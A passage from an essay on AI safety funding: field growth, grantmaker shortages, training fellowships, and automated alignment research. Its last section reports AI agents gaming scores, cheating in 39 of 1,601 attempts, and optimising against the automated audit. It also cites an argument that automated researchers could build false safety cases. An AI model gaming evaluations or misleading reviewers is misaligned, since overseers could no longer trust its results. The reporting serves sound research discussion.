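| 3 | 1,600 | 270 | 1,300 | 160 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 290 | 1,500 | 170 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,600 | 175 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 195 |
| 11 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |

Under the fast plan, openings fall by two-thirds between years 5 and 6, just as the largest group of trainees starts looking for work. Openings also fall at the end of the slow plan, but only by half. These figures assume that the budget keeps up with costs. If the funder freezes the budget while costs rise by 4% a year, which is roughly what happened to the NIH, the field loses about 80 posts in year 6 and has room for only 20 recruits.

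If disruption costs rise with the square of the number of people added in a year, and adding 100 people costs $10 million, then adding 200 costs $40 million. Total disruption costs are then $200 million under the fast plan and $100 million under the slow plan.

But the fast plan delivers more research early. By the end of year 5, it has paid for 8,000 years of researchers' work, compared with 6,500 under the slow plan. Freeman and Van Reenen say they leave out any special benefit of having results sooner. That may be reasonable for medical research in general, but if a danger might arrive in year 6, the extra 1,500 years of work could easily be worth $100 million in disruption. They also accept that a sudden jump is better when most of the cost is fixed and can't be recovered, which is truer of a computing cluster than of a team of people.

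AI safety funders therefore have good reason to grow the field faster than the NIH case suggests, if they plan for the end of that growth. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small payment to each grant that universities would have to save to support researchers when budgets level off. In the fast plan, setting aside 5% of the budget in each of the five growth years would pay for 400 researcher-years of work. That would cover the losses from a frozen budget for more than two years, giving researchers time to find other jobs.

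### Too few people to judge proposals

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, is limited more by staff time than by money. In spring 2026, a new AI grantmaker there could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, Coefficient would probably delay granting much of that money by a year.

The table divides each funder's expected 2026 giving by the number of staff who work on AI safety, using Manifund's estimates of both.

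| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 1 | $40M |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2 | $23M |
| Coefficient Giving | $1B | 75 | $13M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 18 | $11M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 10 | $6M |
| Manifund | $8M | 2 | $4M |

The staff numbers aren't fully comparable. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team and may employ more. Coefficient's 75 includes a share of its operations and communications staff. Counting only the 43 people on its AI teams would make the figure $23 million per person. Lightcone Commons also pays fifteen part-time evaluators, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays twelve.

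Hiring by one funder can leave a gap at another. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced winners from two calls for proposals that it had planned to decide that summer, though nobody has said that Belinsky's departure caused the delay.

Other funders were slow too. The head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds admitted that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delayed decisions. Lightcone Commons expected recommendations from its first round around 23 October and had published no results by 1 November. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. The Future of Life Institute, another long-standing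 funder, paused its doctoral fellowships while it reconsidered them.

A field can be short of grantmakers and still have good projects that lack money. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new project at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91. If all the winners were among those 91, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.1% of the outside funding expected for the field that year. Large funders have reason not to fund such projects, because a grantmaker who can place $20 million with one organisation loses time by investigating grants of $30,000. Some established groups also want money from several sources so that they don't depend on Coefficient.

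Experienced grantmakers are hard to recruit for the same reason as experienced researchers. Coefficient has hired graduates with little work experience who later directed large sums, but it can hire only so many before it needs more managers. Its hiring rounds have often hired fewer people than planned. Yet its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, so a shortage of managers, rather than applicants, may now be limiting its hiring. Small funders avoid this problem by delegating grant decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve fast grants.

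### Newcomers and the jobs open to them

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and the rest did policy and other work. These counts are rough and probably miss some people inside companies, but they imply growth of about 40% a year. At that rate the field doubles in about two years, while Coefficient's commitments have risen sixfold.

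AI safety has plenty of newcomers. Many of its research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows were due to finish such programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed the year before. If the field grew by another 40%, it would add around 440 jobs, or one for every five fellows. This comparison overstates the shortage of jobs, because some fellows attend two programmes, return to a degree or already have a job. Still, the fellows are in a similar position to the NIH's postdocs, even though funding for AI safety is still growing.

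Funders are now paying more people to enter the field. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its career-transition funding to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to someone moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and decides in 12 days on average. Its chief executive reported that its staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months, with about 50 planned within another year. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, all but 27 of them in 2026.

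A career grant works if the recipient finds a lasting post when it ends. With so few openings for each trainee, funders would probably achieve more with another dollar by paying experienced researchers to start or enlarge teams, since each new or larger team creates several posts. BlueDot and Coefficient have both begun to fund founders. This approach is slower than paying for training, and riskier because a new organisation may fail and leave its junior staff without jobs.

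In PierreChuzeville's scenario, the field could use only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion that donors would have for it in 2028, and about $20 billion would accumulate unspent before capacity caught up in 2033. The capacity figures are assumptions. They grow by about 49% a year from 2028 to 2035, faster than the number of people in the field grew between 2022 and 2025.

The scenario also defines AI safety narrowly. Under that definition, the field received $0.22 billion in 2025, about two-fifths of the outside funding in Manifund's wider count. The same share of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would be over $700 million. So either funders are already close to the limit the scenario sets for 2028, or the limit is too low.

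### Whether fast growth lowers quality

People who worry about fast growth argue that the best researchers and projects already have funding, so new money goes to weaker ones. Hurried approval makes mistakes more likely. Researchers in a crowded field may also become timid. Freeman and Van Reenen feared this in medicine, where scientists short of money had reason to choose safe topics that reviewers would like.

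The fellowships' rejection rates are evidence against the first of these claims. If a programme accepts 3 applicants in 100 and doubles its places, it adds the people it ranked fourth to sixth. Selection is too imprecise for them to be much worse than the first three. Supervision is harder to expand, because each supervisor would have to take on twice as many people or the programme would need less experienced supervisors. As a programme grows, its supervision will probably get worse well before it runs out of able applicants.

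Evidence on marginal NIH grants is less comforting. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, cited by Freeman and Van Reenen, compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. The winners later published only slightly more, though the difference was larger for younger scientists. Some of those who missed presumably found money elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that the grants were useless. But it suggests that a funder gains little by spending months ranking applications near the cut-off.

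Another objection is that funding safety research can speed up AI development. Methods that make a model follow instructions better also make it easier to sell, and people trained on safety grants may later take jobs building more capable systems. Some funders support both safety and faster progress. Manifund notes that Schmidt Sciences' wider AI portfolio leans towards useful applications and accelerating AI.

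Any one grant probably does little harm, because frontier companies already spend far more on capabilities than safety donors could add. For the same reason, donors gain little by paying for work that companies would fund for their own products. A grantmaker can ask whether a developer would pay for a project anyway, and turn it down if so. Research on testing for dangerous capabilities or monitoring untrusted models usually passes this check more easily than research on improving instruction-following.

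### Automated researchers

If AI systems could do the research, a field with more money than people could buy compute instead. Anthropic has tested this twice with its own model, Claude. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a much weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance that a weak teacher normally loses. The nine copies recovered 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But their best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

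The August study was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude try to fix ten known faults, including deception, leaking private information and flattering users by agreeing with them. (Anthropic first called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is a weaker claim.) For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results.

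A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

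Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents beat the best human method on all seven faults the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

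That comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human's idea than when they chose their own.

In another test, a weaker Claude model wrote training data for an early version of a stronger one. The weaker model closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. But the weaker model was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, and full safety training has to cover much more than ten faults.

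Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour to run an agent, not counting the chips for training. The April experiment cost $22 per hour of agents' work, including training. At these rates, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours of agents' work or 6,700 hours of human researchers' work.

The cost of an experiment depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. At an assumed $3 an hour for a chip, 150 half-hour trials on a single chip would cost $225. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and Chen and colleagues expect research on them to be slower. If each trial took 100 chips for a week, 150 trials would cost about $7.6 million. In that case, money could buy a lot of research without many more people, and the main shortage would be compute.

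This applies only where a test can show whether the method worked. All ten faults already had public tests that people had built and checked. Even with those tests, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

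In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue that AI agents doing the harder parts of alignment research could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as what a laboratory result implies about a more powerful model. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

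Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance is still 20%. A funder who paid for a thousand automated studies instead of ten could therefore become much more confident without being any safer.

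Human research has these weaknesses too, and other sciences usually correct their errors through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a developer may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous model. Their argument is mostly theoretical and concerns systems more advanced than those in Anthropic's experiments. But Anthropic's April report similarly suggests that the main limit on alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them.

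Automation would therefore ease the shortage of people to run experiments sooner than the shortage of people to judge them. Funders can already buy compute to work on faults that have good tests. For other faults, experienced researchers must first work out what a good test would be, and grantmakers, fellowships and new organisations are all trying to hire those researchers.
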